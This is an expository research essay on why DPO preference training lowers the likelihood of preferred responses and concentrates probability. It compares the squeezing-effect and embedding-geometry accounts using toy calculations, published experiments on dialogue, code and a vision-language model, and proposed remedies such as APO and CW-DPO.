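The toy experiments don't test the disputed half. Ren and Sutherland used 50 labels, five features and a learning rate of −0.5, with three kinds of target:

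- **Flat distribution.** Every label started near 0.02. Pushing down label 42 spread its probability evenly over the others.
- **Target at the peak.** Labels 5 to 11 were relatively likely, with 11 the most likely. Pushing down label 11, a stand-in for on-policy data, moved its probability mainly to labels 6, 9 and 10 and left the rest almost unchanged.
- **Target in a valley.** The starting distribution was the same, but the target was label 42, with a probability of roughly $10^{-5}$. Label 11 rose sharply and all the others fell, even labels 6, 9 and 10.

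The last two runs compare a target at the top with one near the bottom. In the first, label 11 is itself the target and has to fall, so the comparison can't show whether pushing down a very unlikely target raises label 11 more than pushing down a moderately likely one. Pushing down label 9, for example, would have tested this.

The trend for bystanders also depends on how the loss uses the target's probability. DPO uses its logarithm. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives the logit gradient for a loss that uses the probability itself and finds an additional factor of $p_y$ in every entry. With that factor, the push on E in the example would have an effective size of 0.01 instead of 1, and A would gain only about 0.001. Negative updates on very unlikely targets would then be nearly harmless.

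*Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) finds the same factor in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores a group of sampled answers against one another. It shows that a negative update raises another token's logit in proportion to $p_y p_v$, where $p_y$ is the target's probability and $p_v$ is the other token's, so the most likely alternative still gets the largest increase. But GRPO divides the target's probability by its value under an earlier copy of the model. While the two copies are close, this division roughly cancels the factor of $p_y$, so the update is no longer much smaller for unlikely targets.

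### Repeated pushes

One push on E leaves A more likely and E less likely than before, so the next push starts from a more peaked distribution and a deeper valley. Here are three pushes of size 1 in a row, with the logit changes recalculated each time:

| Pushes on E | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.805 | 0.139 | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.002 |
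| 2 | 0.893 | 0.080 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.038 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.00006 |

A has gained 0.25, which is 25 times E's starting probability. A's gains shrink from 0.105 to 0.088 and then 0.058, even though the target becomes less likely each time, because the others have less probability left to lose.

By contrast, the three pushes lower B's log-probability by 0.36, 0.56 and 0.75, so each one removes a larger fraction of B's remaining probability than the last. As A approaches certainty, each further push of size $\eta$ lowers every bystander's log-probability by about $\eta$ and the target's by about $2\eta$. Training curves plot log-probabilities, so they can keep falling steadily even when hardly any probability is moving.

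This may explain an odd result in *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026). Mouiche and Bahi reran the toy cases and report that a valley target caused extreme squeezing, but that the update nearly froze, with a maximum change of about $3 \times 10^{-6}$. Ren and Sutherland saw a large jump in the top label's probability in what should be the same case. The two results are compatible if the top label in the rerun already had almost all the probability, since its share could then barely increase.

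Luo and colleagues use curvature to describe how fast the process runs. They track the residual, which is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the target's entry. Under negative steps, the residual grows fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. To first order, this is the same calculation as the test above, in matrix form. The process slows down because the loss's curvature with respect to the logits shrinks towards zero as one label approaches certainty.

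### Large steps and large vocabularies

Finally, Ren and Sutherland claim in their appendix that a higher learning rate or a longer feature vector amplifies all the trends. This is true of the two guaranteed trends, since a larger step leaves the target's probability lower and the probability of $i^*$ higher. For the remaining labels, a larger step can reverse the direction of change.

The push on A raised every other label when $\eta$ was 1. With $\eta = 10$, the same push drops A to 0.021 and raises B to 0.887, while C, D and E all finish below where they started. The large step has concentrated the probability on B instead of flattening the distribution. The rule that pushing down the most likely label spreads its probability therefore requires a step small enough for the first-order test to apply.

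DPO runs normally use small steps. Ren and Sutherland give $5 \times 10^{-7}$ as the learning rate in one set of their language model experiments, and $\beta(1-\sigma(m))$ reduces each step further. The length of the feature vector makes the steps larger, so the learning rate alone doesn't determine $\eta$. Still, training realistically consists of many small pushes rather than one push of size 10, and the distribution changes a little between them.

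They also found the valley effect more obvious with 1,000 labels than with 50, and argue that it should matter in language models, whose vocabularies are far larger. They suggest that the effective learning rate may have been larger in the 1,000-label run, in which case the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vocabulary size. The number of labels doesn't appear in the first-order test. A large vocabulary can still contribute indirectly, because most of its tokens are very unlikely at any given position and so lie far below the threshold when one token dominates.

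### From one token to a whole response

Each token in a rejected response is a separate target, and a response that is very unlikely as a whole can contain many likely tokens. Suppose the earlier example, "Turn off the gas", were the rejected response. The model gave "Call" a higher probability than "Turn", and "oven" a higher probability than "gas", so negative updates at those two positions are guaranteed to raise the probabilities of "Call" and "oven".

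At the other two positions, "off" and "the" were already the most likely tokens. Small downward pushes there would move probability from those tokens to the alternatives. One rejected response can therefore sharpen some predictions and flatten others, and its total log-probability doesn't show which effect is larger. The upward push on the preferred response can also cancel the squeezing at positions where the two responses share the preceding text.

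## Why the push on the preferred response does not cancel the effect

The most serious objection to the squeezing argument is that DPO also pushes up the preferred response with equal weight. This push fully cancels the squeezing effect where the two responses share the preceding text, but not after they diverge.

### Where the preceding text is the same

Take a position where both responses have the same text so far, but the preferred one continues with token $y^+$ and the rejected one with $y^-$. The downward push changes each logit by $\eta\,(p_i - \mathbb{1}[i=y^-])$, as in the single negative step, and the upward push changes it by $\eta\,(\mathbb{1}[i=y^+] - p_i)$. The sum is

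$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,\big(\mathbb{1}[i=y^+] - \mathbb{1}[i=y^-]\big)$$

The two $p_i$ terms, which caused the squeezing, cancel. One logit rises by $\eta$, another falls by $\eta$, and the rest do not change.

In the five-label example, pushing down E alone raised A from 0.70 to 0.805. If the update also pushes up D, A instead falls to 0.659. B and C shrink by the same percentage, so A no longer gains at their expense. If D is the rejected token and E the preferred one, A rises, but only to 0.706, and B and C again change by the same percentage as A.

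The preferred token can't lose probability in this setting because no other logit rises as much as its own. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove that this holds throughout training on one prompt with one-token answers, provided the hidden embedding stays fixed. The hidden embedding is the vector the network computes from the text so far, called the feature vector in the logistic regression model. They conclude that the squeezing effect does not fully explain why preferred responses lose probability. Ren accepts the calculation and reports the same cancellation in the thesis.

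### After the responses diverge

Ren replies that the two responses soon stop sharing a context. Suppose the preferred response begins "I think" and the rejected one "I don't believe". At "I", the two pushes cancel entirely. At the second position, the context is still shared, so the update raises "think", lowers "don't" and causes no squeezing. From the third position on, each push acts in its own context. The update lowers "believe" after "I don't", and the preferred response has no token in that context for the update to raise.

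The contexts still influence each other, because they share one output layer. To see how much, suppose that their hidden embeddings have length 1 and dot product $c$, and that the model predicts the same distribution $p$ in both. With the embeddings fixed, the logits in the rejected response's context change by

$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,\big((1-c)\,p_i + c\,\mathbb{1}[i=y^+] - \mathbb{1}[i=y^-]\big)$$

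The squeezing term appears again, multiplied by $1-c$. The table shows the five-label example with D as the preferred token, E as the rejected token and $\eta = 1$. Its numbers are calculated for this example, not taken from a paper.

| Label | Before | $c = 1$ (shared context) | $c = 0.5$ | $c = 0$ (unrelated contexts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.659 | 0.743 | 0.805 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.188 | 0.165 | 0.139 |
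| C | 0.05 | 0.047 | 0.038 | 0.030 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.102 | 0.050 | 0.024 |
| E | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

For a small step, A gains as long as $c$ is below about 0.85. Real models probably fall between the extremes. In Llama-3-8B, Razin and colleagues found that over 99% of the dot products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Some cancellation should therefore be normal even after the responses diverge, although we can't infer the size of a dot product from its sign.

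In the preferred response's context, the same calculation gives a softmax term of $-(1-c)\,p_i$, which flattens the distribution. This is a problem for the squeezing account, because the argmax sequence is scored in those contexts. In this simple model, which uses one position from each response, the update would normally lower the probability of the most likely token there, unless that token is the preferred one. If the argmax sequence gains probability at positions where it differs from the preferred response, the cause must be other positions, other training examples or changes to the embeddings.

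### Three factors in an update

Ren and Sutherland have a general formula for this kind of spillover. After one gradient step on example $u$, the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the possible next tokens in example $o$ change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid o) \approx -\eta\; \mathcal{A}(o)\; \mathcal{K}(o,u)\; \mathcal{G}(u)$$

where $\eta$ is now the plain learning rate. The factors are easiest to read from right to left:

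- $\mathcal{G}(u)$ is the error signal, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at $u$. For SFT it is the predicted distribution with 1 subtracted from the entry of the correct token.
- $\mathcal{K}(o,u)$ measures similarity. It multiplies the gradients of the logits at $o$ and at $u$, taken over all the network's parameters, and so converts a push on the logits at $u$ into a change in the logits at $o$. Its technical name is the empirical neural tangent kernel.
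- $\mathcal{A}(o)$ depends only on the current prediction at $o$. It converts the logit changes into log-probability changes by subtracting their weighted average.

Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with handwritten digits. Training on an image of a 4 also raises the probability the network gives to "4" for an image of a 9, because the two look alike. It has little effect on the network's predictions for images that look different.

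DPO has two error signals, so the formula becomes

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid o) \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(o)\big[\mathcal{K}(o,u^+)\,\mathcal{G}^+ - \mathcal{K}(o,u^-)\,\mathcal{G}^-\big]$$

Both $\mathcal{G}^+$ and $\mathcal{G}^-$ contain the predicted distribution, multiplied by $\beta(1-\sigma(m))$. For a whole response, we sum these terms over its tokens, each with its own context. At a shared context, the two kernels are equal, so the predicted distributions cancel. At other contexts, the kernels differ, and part of the predicted distribution term remains.

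The formula describes one small step. To reason about thousands of steps, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable during training. This is weaker than assuming $\mathcal{K}$ never changes, which they think may be too strong for fine-tuning a language model. They report testing the weaker assumption in experiments on both digits and language models.

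$\mathcal{K}$ is usually summarised by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norm measures how strongly two examples interact but not in which direction. Whether an upward and a downward push cancel also depends on direction, so stable norms would support the general picture but would not show that squeezing still occurs in a paired update.

### Do the downward pushes add up?

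Ren considers three forces on a preferred response in a dataset of $N$ examples. Training on the response itself pushes it up strongly. Training on its rejected partner pushes it down somewhat less strongly. Training on the rejected response in each of the other $N-1$ examples pushes it down very slightly, but together these small pushes can outweigh the upward one.

The thesis sums this up as "Positive gradients scatter, negative gradients unite." Many continuations are acceptable after "My favorite video game is", and different training examples push up different ones, so the upward pushes spread probability across many tokens. Downward pushes also land on different tokens, but each one moves probability to the same token, the one that is already most likely.

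This argument has a gap. Ren leaves out the other examples' preferred responses because unrelated examples in a diverse dataset have little influence on each other, but the same reasoning applies to their rejected responses, which Ren keeps. Each upward push also has a softmax term, with the opposite sign to that of a downward push. If the other examples' preferred and rejected responses were equally similar to the context in question and had equally strong error signals, their softmax terms would cancel on average.

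The downward pushes can accumulate only if the upward and downward pushes are unequal, and there are reasons to expect this. A longer rejected response contributes more downward pushes, and the error signals can also differ a lot in size. Suppose the leading token has a probability of 0.9 in some context and the rejected token has 0.01. The downward push on the rejected token raises the leader's logit by $0.9\eta$. In a similar context where the preferred token is the leader, the upward push raises its logit by only $0.1\eta$, because there is little error left to correct. That increase adds to the sharpening instead of opposing it. After SFT on the preferred responses, many of their tokens should already be leaders. The scattering that Ren describes applies where the preferred token is not yet the leader.

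For one-token responses, Razin and colleagues derive exactly how another prompt's pair affects the probability of this prompt's preferred token. The pair can lower that probability even if the token appears nowhere in it. This happens when the model, given this prompt, assigns a higher probability to the other pair's preferred token than to its rejected one, and the hidden embeddings of the two prompts have a positive dot product (as they did for every pair of prompts in one dataset they checked). But the two responses in the other pair share a context, so their softmax terms cancel, and the pair shifts probability towards its own preferred token instead of towards whichever token is already most likely.

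### The two-token experiment

Ren tests accumulation in a toy model that has a 16-token vocabulary and predicts each token from the previous one alone. Each possible previous token has a fixed random feature vector, and training changes only the output layer. Ren draws a positive and a negative sequence of equal length, choosing every token uniformly at random. One run trains only on the positive sequence, and the other also pushes down the negative sequence with equal strength.

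The 16 predicted distributions became flatter with positive updates only but noticeably more peaked with paired updates, although the leading token could change during paired training.

SFT on this data should flatten the distribution whatever the dynamics, since the best prediction for uniformly random tokens is a uniform distribution. The peaks may have a simpler cause than squeezing. Both sequences come from the same random process, and the upward and downward pushes are equally strong, so the first update is zero on average over all the sequences that could have been drawn. The peaks must therefore start from chance differences between the two sequences, such as token 3 following token 7 twice in the positive sequence and once in the negative one.

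Chance differences alone can make a distribution peakier by spreading out the logits. For example, if 16 logits start equal and an update raises eight by 1 and lowers the other eight by 1, the largest probability rises from 0.0625 to 0.110. Squeezing can make the distribution even peakier in contexts that received more downward than upward pushes, but the final shapes don't show how much each process contributed.

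The experiment shows that equal and opposite pushes can leave a model with sharper predictions. In one respect it is a hard test for squeezing, because the same 16 contexts recur in both sequences and the pushes have many chances to cancel. Long contexts in real responses rarely recur. In other respects the test is too easy. The toy loss is a plain log-likelihood without DPO's factor $\beta(1-\sigma(m))$, so the updates do not weaken as the margin grows. Real preferred and rejected responses also differ systematically, and a real network's hidden embeddings change. The experiment therefore suggests that squeezing could accumulate in a language model, but it does not estimate by how much.

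### Embedding geometry as the other account

Razin and colleagues start with the case where squeezing cancels, and find that the preferred response can still lose most of its probability. Each of their prompts comes from the Persona dataset and contains a statement that the model must agree or disagree with in one token. They ran one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens and then trained with DPO on a single prompt, so no later tokens or other DPO examples could interfere.

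The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", another form of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
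| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |

The "other forms" differ only in capitalization or a leading space, so likelihood displacement was harmless in some of these cases, including the one with the largest fall in the table. When the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, however, probability often moved to tokens with the opposite meaning, which Razin and colleagues call catastrophic displacement. They found similar results without the SFT stage.

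Their explanation is that training changes the hidden embedding too. Each token has an unembedding, a vector $W_i$ in the output layer, and its logit is the dot product of $W_i$ with the hidden embedding $h$. Raising $y^+$ relative to $y^-$ moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, which changes the logit of every token whose unembedding has a component in that direction. For a small step, the full change is

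$$\Delta z_i \approx C\,\Big(|h|^2\big(\mathbb{1}[i=y^+]-\mathbb{1}[i=y^-]\big) + W_i\cdot(W_{y^+}-W_{y^-})\Big)$$

with $C = \eta\,\beta\,(1-\sigma(m))$. The softmax term is still absent. In the three-factor formula, fixed embeddings make $\mathcal{K}$ a multiple of the identity matrix at a single context, and trainable embeddings add the table of dot products between all the unembeddings.

As an invented example, suppose the unembeddings are (1, 0) for "No", (2, −1) for "Never" and (−1, 0) for "Yes", where the first coordinate measures how negative the word is. "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1), which points away from negation because "Never" is the more negative of the two. If $C$ is 1 and $|h|^2$ is 0.5, the logits of "No", "Never" and "Yes" change by −0.5, −3.5 and +1. Starting from probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, "No" falls to 0.65, "Never" almost disappears and "Yes" rises to 0.34.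 The margin between "No" and "Never" has grown, but only "Yes", which was neither the preferred nor the rejected response, has become more likely.

### Similar responses and lost refusals

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts which pairs will cause displacement, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\text{CHES} = H^+\!\cdot H^- - |H^+|^2$$

$H^+$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred response, and $H^-$ is the same sum for the rejected response. The score has the same form as the gradient entanglement condition, with embeddings in place of gradients. Higher scores predict larger drops in the probability of the preferred response.

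They tested the CHES score on three models and two datasets by training on subsets of 512 pairs from five levels of the ranking. On UltraFeedback, a higher score went with a larger fall in the preferred response's likelihood in every model, and the preferred responses in the lowest-scoring subsets became more likely. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor the dot product of the responses' last hidden embeddings predicted the falls. CHES partly reflects length, because most of the dot products are positive and a longer rejected response adds more positive terms. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one.

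They also trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of such requests, each model wrote two answers, and a judge model labelled them as refusals or non-refusals. Refusals were preferred over non-refusals, and a reward model chose between answers with the same label. In over 70% of cases both answers were refusals, so DPO was often pushing down the probability of one refusal in favour of another.

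The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar falls on test prompts. It did not fall when the models were trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, which is good evidence that the choice of pairs caused the damage. We can infer little about loops from this, because the models became more willing to comply, not more repetitive. The responses were also on-policy, so displacement can do serious harm without the unlikely rejected responses that the squeezing account relies on.

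### How far the accounts agree

The two accounts overlap more than the dispute over cancellation suggests. For longer responses, the analysis by Razin and colleagues contains a coefficient for each combination of a preferred and a rejected position, which CHES replaces with 1. With $p$ as the model's prediction at the preferred position and $q$ as its prediction at the rejected one, the coefficient is

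$$\alpha = \mathbb{1}[y^+=y^-] + \sum_i p_i q_i - q_{y^+} - p_{y^-}$$

When $\alpha$ and the dot product of the two embeddings are both positive, the downward push on the rejected token also lowers the preferred one. If the tokens differ but the predictions in the two contexts are the same, $\alpha$ equals $S - p_{y^+} - p_{y^-}$, with $S = \sum_i p_i^2$. This is positive exactly when the preferred token's probability is below the threshold under which a single negative step squeezes it. The formula therefore already includes squeezing, as spillover from one context to another.

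Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients are mostly positive in real models and datasets, as we would expect from squeezing. Some may be positive simply because the same word occurs in both responses and the update lowers its probability in one of them.

The accounts still differ about where the probability goes. Ren and Sutherland expect squeezing to concentrate it on whatever was already most likely under the model. In the one-token experiments, the preferred token was usually the most likely one before DPO, with an average probability between 0.65 and 0.99. It lost probability to tokens that had started with much less, a shift that alignment with $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$ explains but squeezing does not. But this geometric account gives no general reason for the argmax sequence to gain probability, and Razin and colleagues say it is hard to predict which kinds of longer responses will.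 Their theory covers the change at a given moment, not over a whole run.

Ren and Sutherland write that the two analyses do not contradict each other, and leave the discrepancy and a full treatment of paired pushes on sequences to future work. The later thesis interprets the objection to mean that a one-step analysis misses interactions over many steps. But the proof by Razin and colleagues already covers every step of training on one prompt. They ask for an analysis in which the hidden embeddings change, and the two-token experiment keeps them frozen. To distinguish the two explanations, one could record which tokens gain at each position of a real response and check whether their starting probabilities or their unembeddings better predict the gains.

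## What happened in measured training runs

If squeezing happens in real language models, DPO should lower the probability of almost any response one checks and raise the probability of the model's most likely tokens. Ren and Sutherland looked for this pattern by repeatedly scoring a fixed set of responses during training.

They fine-tuned six models: Pythia with 410 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, and Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion. The training set had 5,000 random pairs from Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback. They took 500 of those 5,000 prompts as a probe set and tracked 14 responses to each:

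| Group | Responses |
|---|---|
| Answers to the prompt | the preferred response, the rejected response, three rewordings of each, and the model's own reply before fine-tuning |
| Fluent text that doesn't answer it | the preferred response to another training prompt, the preferred response to a test prompt, and an unrelated English sentence |
| Scrambled text | the words of the preferred response in random order, and the words of another sentence in random order |

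Every 25 updates, they computed the log-probability of these responses under teacher forcing and averaged over the 500 prompts.

The model reworded each labelled response once, and ChatGPT wrote two more versions, one meant to keep the meaning and change the wording, the other meant to keep the form and change the meaning. ChatGPT didn't always change the meaning when asked to. In the dialogue about cigarette smell, it turned the rejected response, an offer of help, into another offer of help.

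### The same responses under SFT

SFT also makes most other responses less likely, so it serves as a baseline for the DPO curves. Under SFT, the preferred response's average log-probability rose from −130 to −90. The log-probabilities of the rejected response, the ChatGPT rewordings and the unrelated sentences rose slightly at first and then fell.

Ren and Sutherland explain the downturn by two opposing influences. Learning the preferred response also raises the probability of similar text, but this effect weakens as the model fits the response and the error signal shrinks. Meanwhile, probabilities must sum to one, so raising the preferred response's probability leaves less for everything else. Scrambled text is too unlike the preferred response to benefit much from the first influence, and its probability fell from the start. Preferred responses to test prompts generally began to lose probability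 later than the unrelated sentences, which were descriptive statements and less like the training replies.

One kind of response, the preferred response to a *different* training prompt, kept becoming more likely throughout. The model had trained on that response, but never with the probe prompt. Ren suggests that this could explain some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with phrases it learned for another.

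### What fell under DPO

Under DPO, the log-probability of the preferred response also fell. Ren and Sutherland say in their main text that none of the tracked responses became more likely, but their appendix describes the preferred response's log-probability as rising first and then falling. It always fell more slowly than that of the rejected response, so the margin kept growing.

The rewordings never appeared in the training data, and their order is informative:

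- The preferred response fell more slowly than its ChatGPT rewordings.
- The rejected response fell faster than its ChatGPT rewordings.
- Rewordings of the preferred response fell more slowly than rewordings of the rejected one.

We would expect this if each push also affects similar text. The last comparison is the cleanest because ChatGPT wrote the text on both sides. In a separate SFT experiment, Ren and Sutherland found that the models treated all ChatGPT-written responses as very similar, however much their meanings differed. A gap between a dataset response and its ChatGPT rewording could therefore partly reflect ChatGPT's style.

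The appendix shows the same ordering for Pythia 410M, 1B and 2.8B and for Qwen1.5-0.5B, and Ren describes the trends as consistent from 410 million to 3 billion parameters. However, the ordering doesn't distinguish squeezing from gradient entanglement or embedding geometry, which would also make similar responses move together.

The drop in probability of all 14 tracked responses also doesn't show where the probability went. Responses of this length are so improbable that the 14 together hold practically none of the model's probability, so they could all become less likely while the model's usual outputs improved.

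After four epochs of DPO on Qwen1.5-1.8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the model's replies to those of the SFT model in 67% of comparisons, and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 64%. These comparisons left out degenerate replies, so they don't measure whether loops became more common. But they do show that the replies that don't break down can improve even as the likelihood of the preferred response falls.

### The argmax sequence

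The more specific evidence for squeezing is that the average log-probability of the argmax sequence rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. This sequence consists of the model's most likely token after each prefix of the preferred response.

For a 100-token response, this would mean that the geometric mean probability of the top token rose from 0.32 to 0.53. Both values would be lower for shorter responses. The model became much more confident about its next token, but not near-certain at every position.

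Ren and Sutherland point out that this rise of 50 is larger than the preferred response's rise of 40 under SFT. That comparison shows the size of the effect, but it compares the argmax sequence under DPO with the preferred response under SFT. Comparing the argmax sequence under both methods would be better. The argmax sequence can never score below the preferred response, so it must have ended the SFT run at −90 or higher. SFT can therefore sharpen predictions considerably too.

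In an appendix, Ren and Sutherland make the direct comparison and find that under DPO, the probability of the argmax sequence rises faster and the probability remaining for all other tokens falls faster. The rise is measured, but the fall is partly estimated. The remaining probabilities became too small for the software to represent, so Ren and Sutherland filled in part of that curve by extending a straight line.

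In the simplest case of the paired-update analysis, with one position from each response and fixed embeddings, the update should flatten predictions after a preferred prefix unless the preferred token is already the most likely. The argmax probe uses preferred prefixes, but the predictions became sharper. Either something the simple case omits outweighs the flattening, or the sharpening comes mainly from positions where the preferred token is already the most likely.

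The second possibility matters because the argmax total includes tokens that the preferred response and the argmax sequence share. Here is the "Turn off the gas" example again, with invented probabilities before and after training:

| Preferred token | Before | After | Most likely token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | 0.05 | 0.01 | Call | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| off | 0.70 | 0.95 | off | 0.70 | 0.95 |
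| the | 0.90 | 0.99 | the | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| gas | 0.20 | 0.05 | oven | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Log-probability** | −5.07 | −7.66 | | −1.67 | −1.27 |

The preferred response became less likely and the argmax sequence more likely, as in the experiment. But "Call" and "oven" did not become more likely. The argmax sequence's whole rise came from "off" and "the", which the preferred response also contains. Plotting the positions where the two sequences agree separately from those where they differ would show how much of the rise in the experiment has this harmless source.

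Ren and Sutherland recompute the most likely token at each measurement, so the argmax sequence at the end of training may differ from the one at the start. If squeezing occurs, probability should move to the token that was most likely *before* the update. But the argmax total can also rise if a different token overtakes that one. Tracking the tokens that were most likely at the start of training would be a stricter test of squeezing.

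Ren and Sutherland write that with the argmax result "the missing probability mass is found". This is reasonable for individual token predictions, where a higher top probability leaves less for the other tokens, but it doesn't hold for whole responses. A log-probability of −63 is a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-28}$, and even that isn't the chance that the model would write the argmax sequence. The probe also doesn't use generated text, so the rise isn't a count of loops.

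### More SFT before DPO

Ren and Sutherland also ran DPO after 0, 1 and 10 epochs of SFT on the preferred responses, with the same learning rate in both stages. The likelihood of most tracked responses fell much faster under DPO than it had under SFT, and the falls were steeper after longer SFT. They note that Rafailov and others had already reported in 2024 that longer SFT makes the preferred response's decline worse.

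Their explanation is that SFT makes the model's predictions more peaked and eventually makes the rejected response less likely. Both changes should leave less probability for outputs other than the most likely one after a negative update. The second change fits the 10-epoch run better than the 1-epoch run, because their SFT curves show the rejected response's probability rising before it falls. After one epoch, the rejected response may be more likely than it was before SFT.

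The probability of the preferred responses may also have fallen faster partly because, after 10 epochs, the model had fitted all 5,000 of them so closely that almost any further change to its parameters would make them less likely. This wouldn't explain why the probability of scrambled text, which the model never fitted, also fell faster. The published curves for these runs don't include the argmax sequence, so they show faster decay but don't directly show that probability became more concentrated.

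### Code preferences

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with programs instead of dialogue. It used 2,500 training pairs, 500 probe prompts and three models: DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B and 1.5B. The preferred program was the correct one in one task and the more efficient one in the other.

The pattern was the same in both tasks. SFT steadily raised the probability of the preferred program. DPO lowered the probability of every tracked program, with the rejected one and its variants falling most, while the probability of the argmax sequence rose. DPO lowered the preferred program's probability even when it followed SFT. These results are useful confirmation because they come from a separate group using different models and a different kind of text, although the design closely copies the original and the models are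 about as small.

Yin and colleagues don't think the concentration is always harmful. If the preferred program is correct, moving probability away from it has little benefit. But the preferred program in an efficiency dataset may not be the fastest one possible, and the model's most likely output could be better. They therefore expect SFT alone to suffice for correctness, and SFT followed by DPO to work best for efficiency. They report that experiments on six coding tasks supported both expectations.

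The probe gives less support to the proposed mechanism. For the efficiency task, it also tracked programs faster than the preferred one, and under DPO alone these lost probability along with the other tracked programs. Other fast programs may have gained probability, but a rise in the argmax sequence's probability doesn't show this, because its tokens are chosen after prefixes from other text and need not form a working program.

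They also give a small example of how DPO can abandon the preferred answer:

| | Preferred | Rejected | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| A model with zero DPO loss | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| The model with zero SFT loss | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The loss permits the middle row, but ordinary training wouldn't reach it if each answer had its own logit. As in the shared-context case, the update would raise the preferred answer's logit, lower the rejected answer's and leave the third unchanged. One step of size 1 gives the preferred, rejected and third answers probabilities of 0.587, 0.053 and 0.360, and further steps move the preferred answer's probability towards 1. Reaching the middle row requires some interaction between answers, such as the spillover between contexts in a real network.

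Yin and colleagues propose a remedy called Adaptive Preference Optimization (APO), which mixes the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the response's tokens. If the average token log-probability is −2, $\alpha$ is 0.14 and SFT dominates. At −0.5, $\alpha$ is 0.61 and DPO has the larger share. With this loss, the preferred program gained probability in both tasks. In the efficiency task, the faster program ended up more likely than under SFT alone, which is better evidence that DPO helped than the argmax curve is.

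### A vision-language model with 72 billion parameters

The models in both experiments are small and old by 2026 standards. In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger one, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which takes images as well as text. They trained it to caption photographs from COCO, a standard image dataset.

For their test of squeezing, they ran plain DPO on 10,000 examples and compared the model's predictions before and after on 1,000 others. They ran their own variant, Cooling-Weighted DPO (CW-DPO), on the same data from the same starting model:

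| Measure | Plain DPO | CW-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance from the starting model | about 0.45 | about 0.15 |
| Probability of the top token in sample predictions | often above 80% | 50–60% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.25 | 0.08–0.10 |
| CIDEr (caption quality) | 137.2 | 142.6 |

Total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A value of 0.45 is a large change, but it doesn't by itself show that probability became more concentrated. The top-token figures do show this, although they come from selected examples rather than an average over the whole probe set. Expected calibration error measures the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. It roughly doubled under plain DPO, from 0.12 to 0.25, so accuracy did not rise enough to justify the extra confidence.

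This is the best evidence here that concentration isn't limited to small models. It is narrower than the evidence from the dialogue experiments, because the captions are short and Zhang and colleagues deliberately trained on "simple examples". Such pairs may produce stronger squeezing than an ordinary preference dataset.

Zhang and colleagues also measured entropy, but during two kinds of SFT, before any DPO. Entropy dropped steeply under standard SFT and stayed higher under their modified version. They call the drop a sign of squeezing, but standard SFT has no negative gradient, so the drop is better evidence that SFT can concentrate predictions without one. The argmax curves for dialogue also suggest this.

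### What cooling changes

CW-DPO reduces the downward push on rejected responses that the model already finds unlikely. It gives each rejected response a weight

$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar{\ell}(y^-) - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\bar{\ell}(y^-)$ is the response's average log-probability per token, $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ is a chosen threshold and $\tau$ controls how gradual the change is. With a threshold of −3 and $\tau$ at 0.5, a rejected response averaging −2 per token has a weight of 0.88, and one averaging −5 has a weight of 0.02. The weight multiplies the rejected response's term in the DPO loss. As it approaches zero, the downward push disappears and only the upward push on the preferred response remains.

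DPO weakens its updates as the margin grows, but Zhang and colleagues argue that this happens too slowly. For example, when the sigmoid of the reward margin is 0.9, each update still has a fifth of its initial weight, even though the rejected response may already be very unlikely.

If pushes on unlikely responses cause the damage, removing them should help. Zhang and colleagues tested parts of the method separately, with these CIDEr scores on COCO:

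| Version | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Full method | 142.6 |
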